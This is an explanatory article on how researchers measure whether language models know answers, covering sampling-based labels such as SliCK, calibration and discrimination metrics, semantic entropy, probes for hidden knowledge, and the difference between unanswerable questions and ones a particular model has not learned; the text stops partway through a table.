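# Do language models know what they know? Classifying questions as known, uncertain or unknown

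## What it means for a language model to know an answer

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting it one piece at a time. It learns many facts from training on enormous quantities of web text, and people now ask it factual questions without giving it a document to consult. A single model answers some questions correctly nearly every time (known), others only on some attempts (uncertain), and others almost never (unknown).

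The sorting matters because the model usually produces a fluent answer in all three cases. A false statement that a model presents as fact is a hallucination. One remedy is abstention, in which the model declines to answer because it does not know. Abstention helps only if the model, or a tool attached to it, can tell the three kinds of question apart.

### From a question to a distribution over answers

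Language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. A language model, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it, assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. Answering a question is a special case of this. Given "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" and a cue that an answer comes next, a good model puts a high probability on "Charles". Once "Charles" is part of the text, it puts a high probability on "Darwin". The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps, which Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, write as

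$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

where $q$ is the question and $a_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer $a$. If "Charles" has probability 0.9 and "Darwin" has probability 0.95 after it, the full name has probability 0.855. The remaining 0.145 goes to other strings, and some of those ("Charles Robert Darwin", or plain "Darwin") are also right. So a question yields a whole distribution over answers, of which any single reply shows very little.

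Underneath, the network computes a score called a logit for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A setting called temperature, written $\tau$, divides the logits $u$ before that step:

$$P(w) = \frac{\exp(u_w/\tau)}{\sum_v \exp(u_v/\tau)}$$

The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* has a toy example with four candidates for the word after "So long and thanks for": "all", "the", "your" and "that", with logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%. At temperature 0.5, "all" rises to 59% and "that" falls to 2%.

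Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead, so it gives the same answer each time. Sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature approaches zero. If ten answers are sampled at temperature 1, the share that are correct estimates the probability the model gives to correct answers. Lower temperatures bias this estimate because they make the model's favoured answer, right or wrong, appear more often.

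A language model stores facts in its parameters, the numbers (often many billions) that training adjusts. Pretraining adjusts them to reduce the model's errors in predicting the next token across a vast body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with the response the developers want. Fine-tuning can change which questions a model answers correctly and, separately, how readily it declines to answer.

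Between the question and the answer, the network passes the text through many layers, and at each layer every token has a vector, a list of numbers, that represents it in context. These intermediate vectors are the hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from them. The simplest kind is linear:

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, the probe learns $W$ and $b$, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction, for instance "this question is known". The name goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which stressed that such a probe measures only how well a straight boundary separates the classes at a given layer. An accurate probe indicates that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. An inaccurate probe is harder to interpret, as the review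 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, because the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to find it.

### Knowing as answering reliably

Most work in the field defines knowledge by performance. As *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) puts it, a model has a piece of knowledge if it can correctly answer the corresponding question. An influential early version tested this with a single fill-in-the-blank sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is __". One sentence is not enough, because a model may complete it with Berlin and then give Hamburg when the wording changes, as Fierro, Dhar and colleagues note in *Defining Knowledge* (2024). Gekhman and colleagues add that decoding can also mislead, because it picks one token at a time and can end in a wrong answer even when the model gives a higher probability to a correct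 one.

A definition based on frequency works better against these problems. Under this definition, a model knows the answer to a question if it answers correctly nearly every time it is asked. Researchers must choose the threshold. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, required ten correct answers out of ten.

How much variation in the asking to allow is also a choice, and it changes the results a lot. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, define the grade $g(q)$ of a question as the share of gradable responses that are correct, and then separate two notions for a fact $f$:

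$$\text{encodes } f: \ \exists q \in \mathcal{E}_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f: \ \forall q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

The set $\mathcal{E}_f$ contains two tasks that ask the model to reproduce the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact, and the fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either one. The set $Q_f$ contains four ordinary questions, covering two phrasings and two directions (which band first played at this club, and where this band first played), and the fact counts as known only if the model answers all four correctly. On 2,150 facts, frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% but failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer without reasoning first. Reasoning before answering let models recall 40–65% of the facts they encoded but did not directly know. Whether a model counts as knowing a fact therefore depends on how it is asked and under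 what conditions, so two studies can disagree about a model's knowledge without either having made a mistake.

A behavioural definition also has a drawback. Gekhman and colleagues found questions on which a probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Under the definition used here, the model does not know those answers.

Philosophers would require more than correct answers before calling something knowledge. Fierro and colleagues set out five definitions from epistemology. Most require belief, and some also require justification or an honest aim at the truth. One purpose of such conditions is to exclude lucky guesses. Repeating a question helps exclude random ones, since guessing among four equally likely options gives ten correct answers out of ten only about once in a million. But repetition doesn't exclude systematic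 guesses. A model that answers "Italy" whenever it is asked where someone with an Italian surname was born will be right about many of those people every time, without having learned anything about them.

A model can give a true answer, or a consistent one, without knowing the answer. If it names the right author in two attempts out of ten, those two answers are true, but it does not reliably answer the question. If it repeats the same false answer ten times, it is consistent but still does not know the answer.

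Confidence is a number attached to an answer. Researchers compute it from token probabilities or ask the model for a percentage. *Know More, Know Clearer* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes both high confidence in wrong answers and needless uncertainty about right ones.

A model can also say whether it knows an answer, which is different from giving the answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses one prompt that asks the question and another that asks whether the model knows the answer, yes or no. The model generates the two responses separately, and nothing in how it works guarantees that they agree.

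*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that whether a model says "I don't know" depends on something other than whether it knows the answer. The paper reports tests of five open models on obscure facts in Arabic and English. For facts it did not know, Llama-3.1-8B gave some form of "I don't know" 51.5% of the time in Arabic and 5.0% of the time in English. All five models said this more often in Arabic, though the size of the difference varied.

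### Knowing, and being aware of it

A two-by-two grid can sort questions by whether a model knows the answer and whether it is aware of knowing or not knowing it. Cheng and colleagues use this grid for AI assistants and judge awareness by whether the assistant answers or declines. Awareness in this sense does not imply consciousness. The examples below are for an imagined small model, and each question could fall in a different cell for another model.

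| | The model signals that it knows | The model signals that it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **It can answer reliably** | "What's the boiling temperature of water?" It gives 100 °C every time and affirms that it knows. | "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" It would produce Oasis every time, but it declines. |
| **It cannot answer reliably** | "What is the capital of Australia?" It gives Sydney every time and affirms that it knows. | "Who was mayor of Ghent in 1931?" It declines, and its guesses under pressure are wrong. |

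Questions in the lower left cell lead to hallucinations, and in the upper right cell the model fails to use knowledge it has. Cheng and colleagues searched the responses of Llama-2-7b-chat for phrases such as "I don't know" and "not sure" and found very few. So before any special training, nearly every question the model could not answer fell into the lower left cell.

The grid has no natural place for uncertain questions. A rule that requires ten correct answers out of ten puts all of them in the bottom row, including those the model gets right nine times in ten. Authors also use the labels differently. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses "known unknown" to mean a question that has no definitive answer for anyone, such as how many planets there are in the universe. The question of who is mayor of Ghent would not count, because somebody can look up the answer.

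### Scoring a model's confidence

Most signals of self-knowledge are graded rather than yes or no, so researchers need ways to score a set of confidences. Let $p_i$ be the model's confidence on question $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not.

A model is calibrated if its confidences match frequencies: of the answers to which it gives 70%, 70% are right. In symbols, $P(c = 1 \mid p) = p$ for every value of $p$ that occurs. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. It sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins $B_1, \ldots, B_M$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

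$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Discrimination is how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of true positives against the rate of false positives as the cut-off moves. It has a simpler reading, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) presents as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting half:

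$$\text{AUROC} = P(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(p^{+} = p^{-})$$

Chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. The Brier score is the mean squared error between confidence and correctness, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - c_i)^2$$

These measures can give very different results for the same model. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. One gives 60% confidence to every answer. The other gives 51% to each right answer and 49% to each wrong one.

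| | ECE (ten equal-width bins) | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on everything | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2400 |
| 51% when right, 49% when wrong | 0.49 | 1 | 0.2401 |

The constant model is perfectly calibrated because it gives every answer 60% confidence and 60% of its answers are right. But its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust, since it is the same for all of them. *CALIBER (2026)* warns about this case, in which a model looks calibrated by always predicting its average accuracy. The timid model ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but its confidence values are very poor probability estimates, because answers at 51% are always right and answers at 49% are always wrong.

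The constant and timid models have nearly the same Brier score, only slightly better than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would get. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) notes that the Brier score combines calibration and refinement. The constant model's 0.24 comes entirely from the refinement component, while the timid model's score comes entirely from the calibration component. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) mentions sensitivity to bin width among the limitations of ECE. With five bins instead of ten, 49% and 51% fall in the same bin, and the timid model's error drops from 0.49 to 0.098 although its answers and confidences are unchanged.

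Researchers disagree about which property matters more. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because the percentages that models state are often on the wrong scale even when their order is informative. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) objects that AUROC is less useful in deployment because it ignores whether the percentages match how often the model is right, so a model could inflate all its confidences equally and keep its score. Discrimination matters more for sorting known questions from unknown ones, because a cut-off at 50% lets the timid model sort them perfectly, while no rescaling can help the constant model. But someone deciding whether to act on a single answer needs the probability itself to be right.

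*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses AUROC to measure two kinds of separation, between correct and incorrect sampled answers and between questions that a model can answer and those it cannot. A good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the other.

### Two questions to keep apart

An experimenter trying to classify a model's knowledge from outside has an answer key, as many samples as the budget allows and, for open models, the hidden states. Aijaz and colleagues classified 791,060 facts in two languages for each of their five models by sampling eight answers per question. On three of the models, they also trained linear probes, which separated known from unknown facts with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95 before the model generated any tokens.

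To classify questions itself, a model must work without an answer key and give its verdict in its own output, as a stated confidence, a yes or no, or a decision to abstain. An outside probe's success does not show that the model can do this. The best of those probes, at 0.95, read the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, but the same model admitted ignorance on only one in twenty of the English facts it did not know.

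## How a question is labelled known, uncertain or unknown

To label a question as known, uncertain or unknown for a particular model, researchers ask the model the question several times, grade each reply against a reference answer, and compare the share of correct replies with thresholds. The label can change if they use a different model, draw a different number of replies, grade the replies differently or reword the prompt.

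### The four SliCK categories

Much later work builds on SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), a scheme that Gekhman, Yona and colleagues introduced in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They found that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know makes it hallucinate more. To test this, they first had to find out which facts their model knew.

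The model, a base version of Google's PaLM 2, had no training in following instructions, so each prompt began with four solved questions of the same kind. The choice of solved questions affects the reply, so the researchers drew ten sets of them. With each set, they collected one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5. This gave 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in total. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

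$P_{\text{Correct}}(q, a; M, T)$ is the share of model $M$'s answers to question $q$ at temperature $T$ that match the reference answer $a$. The greedy answers give its value at $T = 0$, and the sampled answers give it at $T > 0$.

| Category | $P_{\text{Correct}}$ at $T = 0$ | $P_{\text{Correct}}$ at $T > 0$ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 1 | any value | "Who founded Science of Mind?" Every greedy answer is Ernest Holmes, which is right. |
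| MaybeKnown | between 0 and 1 | any value | "What is the capital of Toledo District?" Some greedy answers are Punta Gorda, which is right, and others are Belmopan. |
| WeaklyKnown | 0 | above 0 | "What kind of work does Scott McGrew do?" The greedy answers include film director and actor. The right answer, journalist, appears only among the sampled ones. |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | "Where is Benedict located?" The reference is Hubbard County. The answers include Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas. |

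HighlyKnown questions count as known here, and MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown questions count as uncertain, although the scheme itself uses "Known" for all three. In EntityQuestions, a set of questions generated from the Wikidata database, 24% were HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown.

Nobody has an independent record of what a model knows, so these labels can't be checked directly. Gekhman and colleagues instead tested whether the labels predicted a model's later answers. They labelled a set of test questions, fine-tuned the model on different questions with no people, places or answers in common, and then asked the test questions again. The fine-tuned model correctly answered 98.0% of the HighlyKnown questions, 67.6% of the MaybeKnown, 14.1% of the WeaklyKnown and 1.8% of the Unknown. This is good evidence that the categories reflect something lasting about the model.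 The number of prompts used for labelling also mattered, because with fewer than ten, the model later answered more of the supposedly Unknown questions correctly.

### Three classes from eight answers

Aijaz and colleagues use a cheaper rule with three classes. They ask each question with a single prompt, sample eight answers at temperature 0.7 and leave out any that broke off before reaching an answer. If $c$ of the $n$ remaining answers are correct, the label is

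$$\text{label} = \begin{cases} \text{known} & \text{if } c/n \ge 0.75 \\ \text{uncertain} & \text{if } 0.25 \le c/n < 0.75 \\ \text{unknown} & \text{if } c/n < 0.25 \end{cases}$$

They call the uncertain class "weak". When all eight answers to a question are valid, the question is known if six or more are correct, uncertain if two to five are correct, and unknown if one or none is correct.

This "unknown" is broader than SliCK's. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, independently on each attempt. At least one of SliCK's 160 sampled answers will almost certainly be right, so the question will be labelled WeaklyKnown or better. The eight-answer rule has a 94% chance of labelling the same question unknown.

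Eight answers are also few enough for luck to affect the label. If the true success rate is $p$, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(c = k) = \binom{8}{k} p^k (1-p)^{8-k}$$

At $p = 0.5$ there are 256 equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers. Of these, 37 contain six or more right answers, 210 contain two to five, and nine contain one or none. The question is therefore labelled known 14.5% of the time, uncertain 82.0% and unknown 3.5%. The same calculation for other success rates gives:

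| True success rate | Known | Uncertain | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | <0.1% | 5.7% | 94.3% |
| 25% | 0.4% | 62.9% | 36.7% |
| 50% | 14.5% | 82.0% | 3.5% |
| 75% | 67.9% | 32.1% | <0.1% |
| 95% | 99.4% | 0.6% | <0.1% |

Labels are reliable when a question's success rate is near 0% or 100%, and less reliable when it is close to a threshold. Aijaz and colleagues drew eight fresh answers from one model, Gemma-4-12B, on each of 5,004 facts they had already labelled. Unknown facts kept their label 98.9% of the time and known facts 93.3%, but uncertain facts only 59.6%. A question with a success rate of exactly 50% would stay uncertain 82% of the time, so many of the uncertain facts probably lie much nearer a threshold. This is to be expected when most facts in the collection are unknown, because the model will happen to answer two out of eight correctly on some of the many facts with low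 success rates, then get fewer right in the next eight.

Other papers treat the uncertain questions differently. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) applies SliCK but keeps only the HighlyKnown and Unknown questions, which removes the questions with the least stable labels. Cheng and colleagues require ten correct answers out of ten, so a question that the model gets right 95% of the time passes only 60% of the time.

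*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) uses a much looser rule. It also takes ten answers, but counts a fact as known if no wrong answer is more frequent than the correct one. A fact with four correct answers and six different wrong ones therefore counts as known. The rule also pools all phrasings of the correct answer but counts each wording of a wrong answer separately. So a model could answer Canberra three times and Sydney seven times and still get credit for knowing the capital of Australia, as long as no single wording of the Sydney answer occurs more than three times.

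### What 791,060 labelled facts look like

The largest set of such labels covers deliberately obscure material. Aijaz and colleagues had a separate model write questions in both Arabic and English about each of 791,060 facts from the Arabic Wikipedia, across 13 subject areas and all levels of popularity. They put the questions to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B and gpt-oss-120B (the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters). Depending on the model and the language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown. Popularity helped only a little, since for every model at least 58% of the facts were unknown even among the tenth whose articles had the most readers.

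The paper's title, *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, refers to how far these sets coincide between models. The measure is the Jaccard index, the size of the intersection of two sets divided by the size of their union:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

For pairs of models from different families, the unknown sets overlapped at 0.75 to 0.91 and the known sets at only 0.16 to 0.61. Much of this contrast is arithmetic, because larger sets overlap more by chance. If two models each failed on a random 90% of facts, independently of each other, their unknown sets would overlap at 0.81/0.99, or 0.82, and their known sets at 0.01/0.19, or 0.05. For the Arabic questions, the researchers compared the overlaps with chance and found that the unknown overlap was 1.1 to 1.6 times the level expected by chance, while the known overlap was 5 to 12 times. Relative to chance, the models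 have more in common in what they know than in what they don't know, so the paper's title fits only the raw figures.

The researchers argue that the raw figures are useful in practice because someone labelling facts for a new model could start from an old model's labels. When they used one model's unknown set to predict another's, 76% to 99% of the predictions were right, which was 4 to 22 percentage points better than calling every fact unknown. A larger model knows more of this material, but not much more. Going from 12 to 31 billion parameters in the Gemma-4 family raised the known share from 6.5% to 12.9% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 17.0% in English, and at least 80% of the facts stayed unknown in both languages.

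Labelling on this scale takes a lot of computing time. All the experiments together took about 9,950 hours on H100 processors, mostly because some of the models write long passages of reasoning before each answer. Unknown facts can be found with far fewer than eight samples. When a single sampled answer was wrong, the eight-answer label was unknown in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 71% to 88% of all facts. But a single answer cannot identify an uncertain fact, since its share of correct answers is either zero or one. On facts that were known or uncertain, one answer reproduced the eight-answer label 57% to 79% of the time, two answers 75% to 87% and four answers 88% to 94%.

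The researchers therefore suggest asking every question once and drawing more answers only where the model seems to know something. This cuts the computation to less than a fifth for Gemma-4-12B, and to between a third and a half for the models that reason by default. However, a question that the model answers correctly half the time has an even chance of being missed on the first try.

The linear probes mentioned earlier take even less compute, because the model doesn't have to generate anything. They worked best on the smallest of the three models, Llama-3.1-8B, and worst on the largest, Gemma-4-31B. Classifiers that used only the length of the question or the popularity of its subject reached an AUROC of at most 0.60, so the probes were detecting more than length or popularity. Their task was easy, though, because the researchers trained and tested them only on known facts and on facts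 for which none of the model's eight answers was correct, leaving out the uncertain ones.

Reasoning before answering changed few labels. With reasoning switched on, Gemma-4-12B's known share rose from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English, and over 75% of the facts remained unknown in each language. On a subset of 150,001 facts, raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high made its reasoning about 20 times longer on average and increased the known share in Arabic from 11.5% to 16.1%. The 16.1% figure may be too high, because nearly half of the high-effort attempts ran out of space before reaching an answer. On unknown facts, at least 98.8% of reasoning tokens came before a wrong answer. The researchers acknowledge that this follows partly from the definition of unknown. Gemma-4-12B and gpt-oss-120B also wrote about twice as much reasoning for unknown facts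 as for known ones, which is more informative.

Other studies find larger benefits from reasoning. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) report in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning gives models access to correct answers that are otherwise effectively out of reach, even for simple questions with no steps to work through. They also found that when a model hallucinates facts while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. Their results may differ from those of Aijaz and colleagues because of which facts the models had encoded. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered only 5–15% of the facts that their frontier models had not encoded, a far smaller share than for encoded facts. If most of the obscure facts from the Arabic Wikipedia were not encoded, reasoning should bring only small gains.

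Labels should therefore state whether the model reasoned first. Aijaz and colleagues used each model's default setting, so Qwen3.6-35B and gpt-oss-120B reasoned and the other three models did not. Even a model that reasons by default may recall less than it could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concluded that they do not reason as well as they can for recall unless prompted.

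### Labels made without an answer key

Aijaz and colleagues also simulated a system that samples one answer and continues only if that answer is correct. For Gemma-4-12B in Arabic, this cut confident wrong answers from 90.3% of questions to 1.6%. But the system needs the reference answer to decide whether to continue. A user who already had that answer would not need to ask the model, so outside a benchmark the label has to be determined another way.

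The usual substitute is output consistency, which is how often a model gives the same answer when asked a question repeatedly. Counting identical strings understates consistency, because it treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) groups the answers by meaning, then measures how spread out they are across the groups.

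Their method has three steps. First they sample ten answers at temperature 1. Then they sort the answers into clusters, using a language model to judge whether each of two answers implies the other in the context of the question. If both implications hold, the answers go into the same cluster. Finally they add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster $c$ and compute the entropy over clusters for the question $x$:

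$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

A simpler version, for models whose token probabilities are unavailable, uses the share of sampled answers in cluster $c$ as $P(c \mid x)$. With ten answers, a model that gives the same answer every time scores 0, one whose answers split six, three and one scores 0.90, and one that gives ten different answers scores 2.30.

Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted whether an answer was wrong with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without clustering and 0.698 for P(True), the probability the model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. The clustering can go wrong. One model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" on one attempt and "1 October 1998" on others. The method put these in separate clusters and flagged the answer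 as a probable hallucination, although it was right. Sampling and comparing the answers takes a lot of computation, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a Bayesian estimator that needs much less.

A deeper problem is that semantic entropy can't distinguish consistently wrong answers from consistently right ones. A model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia ten times out of ten has a semantic entropy of 0, and so does a model that gives Canberra ten times. If low entropy counts as known, the question is labelled known for both models. More samples don't help, since they only confirm that the model is consistent. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, and they exclude errors that a model has learned from its training data.

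Entropy also does not reliably distinguish uncertain questions from unknown ones. Five answers of Canberra and five of Sydney have an entropy of 0.69, and so do five of Melbourne and five of Sydney, although the first set should make the question uncertain and the second unknown. These labels separate stable answers from unstable ones. How closely that matches known and not known depends on how often the model is consistently wrong, which can't be measured without an answer key.

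### Lucky guesses, grading errors and wording

An answer key does not rule out lucky guesses. For example, a question might ask for a composite integer from 1 to 100, meaning one that can be divided by a whole number other than 1 and itself. There are 74 of them, so a model that picks numbers at random is right 74% of the time. The eight-answer rule would label the question known in about 65% of cases, even though the model's picks don't depend on what "composite" means.

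The answers to some factual questions are also easy to guess. In *Inside-Out*, a study of hidden knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues sorted the 24 question types in EntityQuestions by how easy the answers are to guess. Capitals count as easy because there are only about 200 plausible candidates, and occupations because some are much more common than others. Spouses are hard because there are billions of candidates. The researchers kept only four types, which ask for a spouse, an author, a manufacturer or a record label.

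The SliCK counts are consistent with this. Only 5% of the questions about which country something is in were Unknown, against 52% of those about record labels. Some of the difference must reflect real knowledge, since texts mention countries far more often than record labels. But a model that has 170 attempts at naming a country will sometimes name the right one by chance, and one correct answer is enough to take the question out of the Unknown category.

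Grading errors mostly have the opposite effect, because they reject correct answers. The reference answer to "Where is Benedict located?" is Hubbard County, which is in Minnesota, so a model that answered "Minnesota" on all 170 attempts would be right but still be labelled Unknown. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that had failed their exact-match test and found that 90 were wrong. The other ten were paraphrases or answers at a different level of detail.

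Automatic grading is less reliable when names appear in two languages. In a pilot by Aijaz and colleagues, the number of facts counted as known in English rose from six to 30 out of 200 when the researchers added alternative forms of the reference answers. Even with these aliases, the automatic grader's results differed from those of a language model acting as judge on 4.6% to 13.4% of answers, depending on the model tested. In most of these cases, the grader had rejected an answer that the judge accepted. The difference was largest for gpt-oss-120B, which also had the smallest share of unknown facts. The reported shares of unknown facts are therefore best read as upper limits, and a difference of a few percentage points between two models may be due to the grader.

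The wording of the prompt also matters. In *Know2Guess*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored models on how often they correctly answered questions that have an answer and declined invented ones that have none. Changing only the form of the prompt moved Llama-3-8B's score by as much as 0.162 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score combines knowledge with readiness to decline, so this shift does not translate directly into changed labels, but it is a reason to prefer SliCK's ten prompts to the single instruction that Aijaz and colleagues used.

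### Answers a model ranks first but never gives

Every rule so far counts what a model produces. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues instead define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible incorrect answer $\tilde{a}$, and let $S$ be some method of scoring answers with the model. The degree of knowledge is the share of pairs in the right order:

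$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a, \tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q, a) > S(q, \tilde{a})\big]$$

Knowledge is perfect when $K_q = 1$. External scoring methods use the probability that the model gives to an answer, or to the word "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal methods use a probe on the model's hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method ranks answers better than every external one.

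The researchers tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the reference answer when the model had not produced it. The probe's average $K$ was higher than that of the best external method for every model and question type, by 40% on average. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

One of their examples is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" nearly zero. These probabilities ranked the right candidate above the wrong one in only three of the eight pairs. The probe did so in all eight, and ranked "Volvo Buses" first. An eight-answer test would almost certainly have labelled the question unknown.

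In the extreme cases, which made up 9% of the questions, the probe ranked first an answer the model never produced. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a similar split on multiple-choice questions. One probe read the correct option from the hidden states, another read the option the model would choose, and the two diverged.

These results depend on the probe responding to whether an answer is true rather than to some other feature of it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. In the usual setting, where probes judge answers that a model has generated, a classifier using ten features of the visible text matched or outperformed probes on the hidden states. *Inside-Out* avoids part of this problem by comparing candidates for the same question. But in the 9% of cases that matter most, the model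 generated the wrong candidates, while the right one came from a database. The probe had also been trained on pairs in which the right answer was the model's greedy output and the wrong one was a high-temperature sample. If it had learned to respond to how tidy a name looks, it could have favoured the database entry for that reason.

The same critique found some hidden information in a more tightly controlled test. An ant moves around a grid and the model judges a proposed final position, so the wording of the proposal gives no clue to whether it is right. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and a measure based on the model's output scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On long paths, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54, which the paper counts as essentially nothing. Hidden knowledge therefore seems real in at least some cases, but the 40% figure may overstate it.

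A model may still store the answer to a question labelled unknown. Aijaz and colleagues argue that their unknown facts are missing from the models, not merely hard to extract, because the models never gave the right answer for 91–98% of these facts in eight attempts, and because probes could distinguish unknown facts from known ones. But if an answer can be absent from 1,000 samples and still rank first internally, its absence from eight is weak evidence that the model lacks it. And because the researchers trained the probes on labels made from the models' answers, the probes learned to predict which facts a model will produce, which may differ from which facts it stores.

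They add that the difference does not matter in practice. That is fair for someone deciding whether to trust a reply, but the difference matters more to anyone trying to get better answers out of the same model. In *Inside-Out*, using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers made sure that the right answer was among the candidates, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

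## Questions nobody can answer and questions one model cannot answer

A model can be right to reply "I don't know" for two reasons. The question may be one that nobody could answer as asked, because it has a false premise, leaves out information or has no settled answer. Or it may have an answer that this model hasn't learned. Researchers have called both kinds of question "unknown". Here, "unanswerable" means that nobody could answer the question as asked.

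*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses two questions that show the difference. The first, "What do people who are born deaf hear when they think?", is unanswerable because the experience varies from person to person. The second asks for the wording of a joke that somebody removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has one answer, but few models will have learned it. A careful reader who knows nothing about the model can still see what is wrong with the first question. The wording of the second shows only that the fact is obscure. Whether a given model has learned the fact depends on its training, so the model needs some information about itself to tell. This is also why one person can label a question unanswerable for all models, while the label "unknown" has to be assigned separately for each model.

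False premises complicate the distinction between questions nobody can answer and questions one model cannot answer. *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) pairs two questions, which animal sits on top of the men's Wimbledon trophy and which fruit does. The trophy has a pineapple on top, so only the fruit question has an answer. Both questions are equally well formed, and a model can reject the animal question only if it knows what is on the trophy; if it doesn't know, it should decline both.

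Repeated sampling works well for finding unstable answers, but it can't show whether a model should decline because nobody can answer the question or because the model itself doesn't know. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) uses the standard statistical terms epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the task or the data. A model that knows every winner may answer "Who won the World Cup?" with Brazil on one attempt and Germany on the next, because the question doesn't name a year. A model that knows nothing about football may guess the same two answers.

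### SelfAware and Known-Unknown Questions

One early study of whether large language models know what they don't know used unanswerable questions. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, collected 2,858 candidates from websites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three analysts all judged unanswerable. They sorted a random 100 of these into five categories:

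| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completely subjective | 27% | Whether you would rather go into space or explore the deep sea |
| No scientific consensus | 25% | Whether we are alone in the universe |
| Philosophical | 23% | "How come god was born from nothingness?" |
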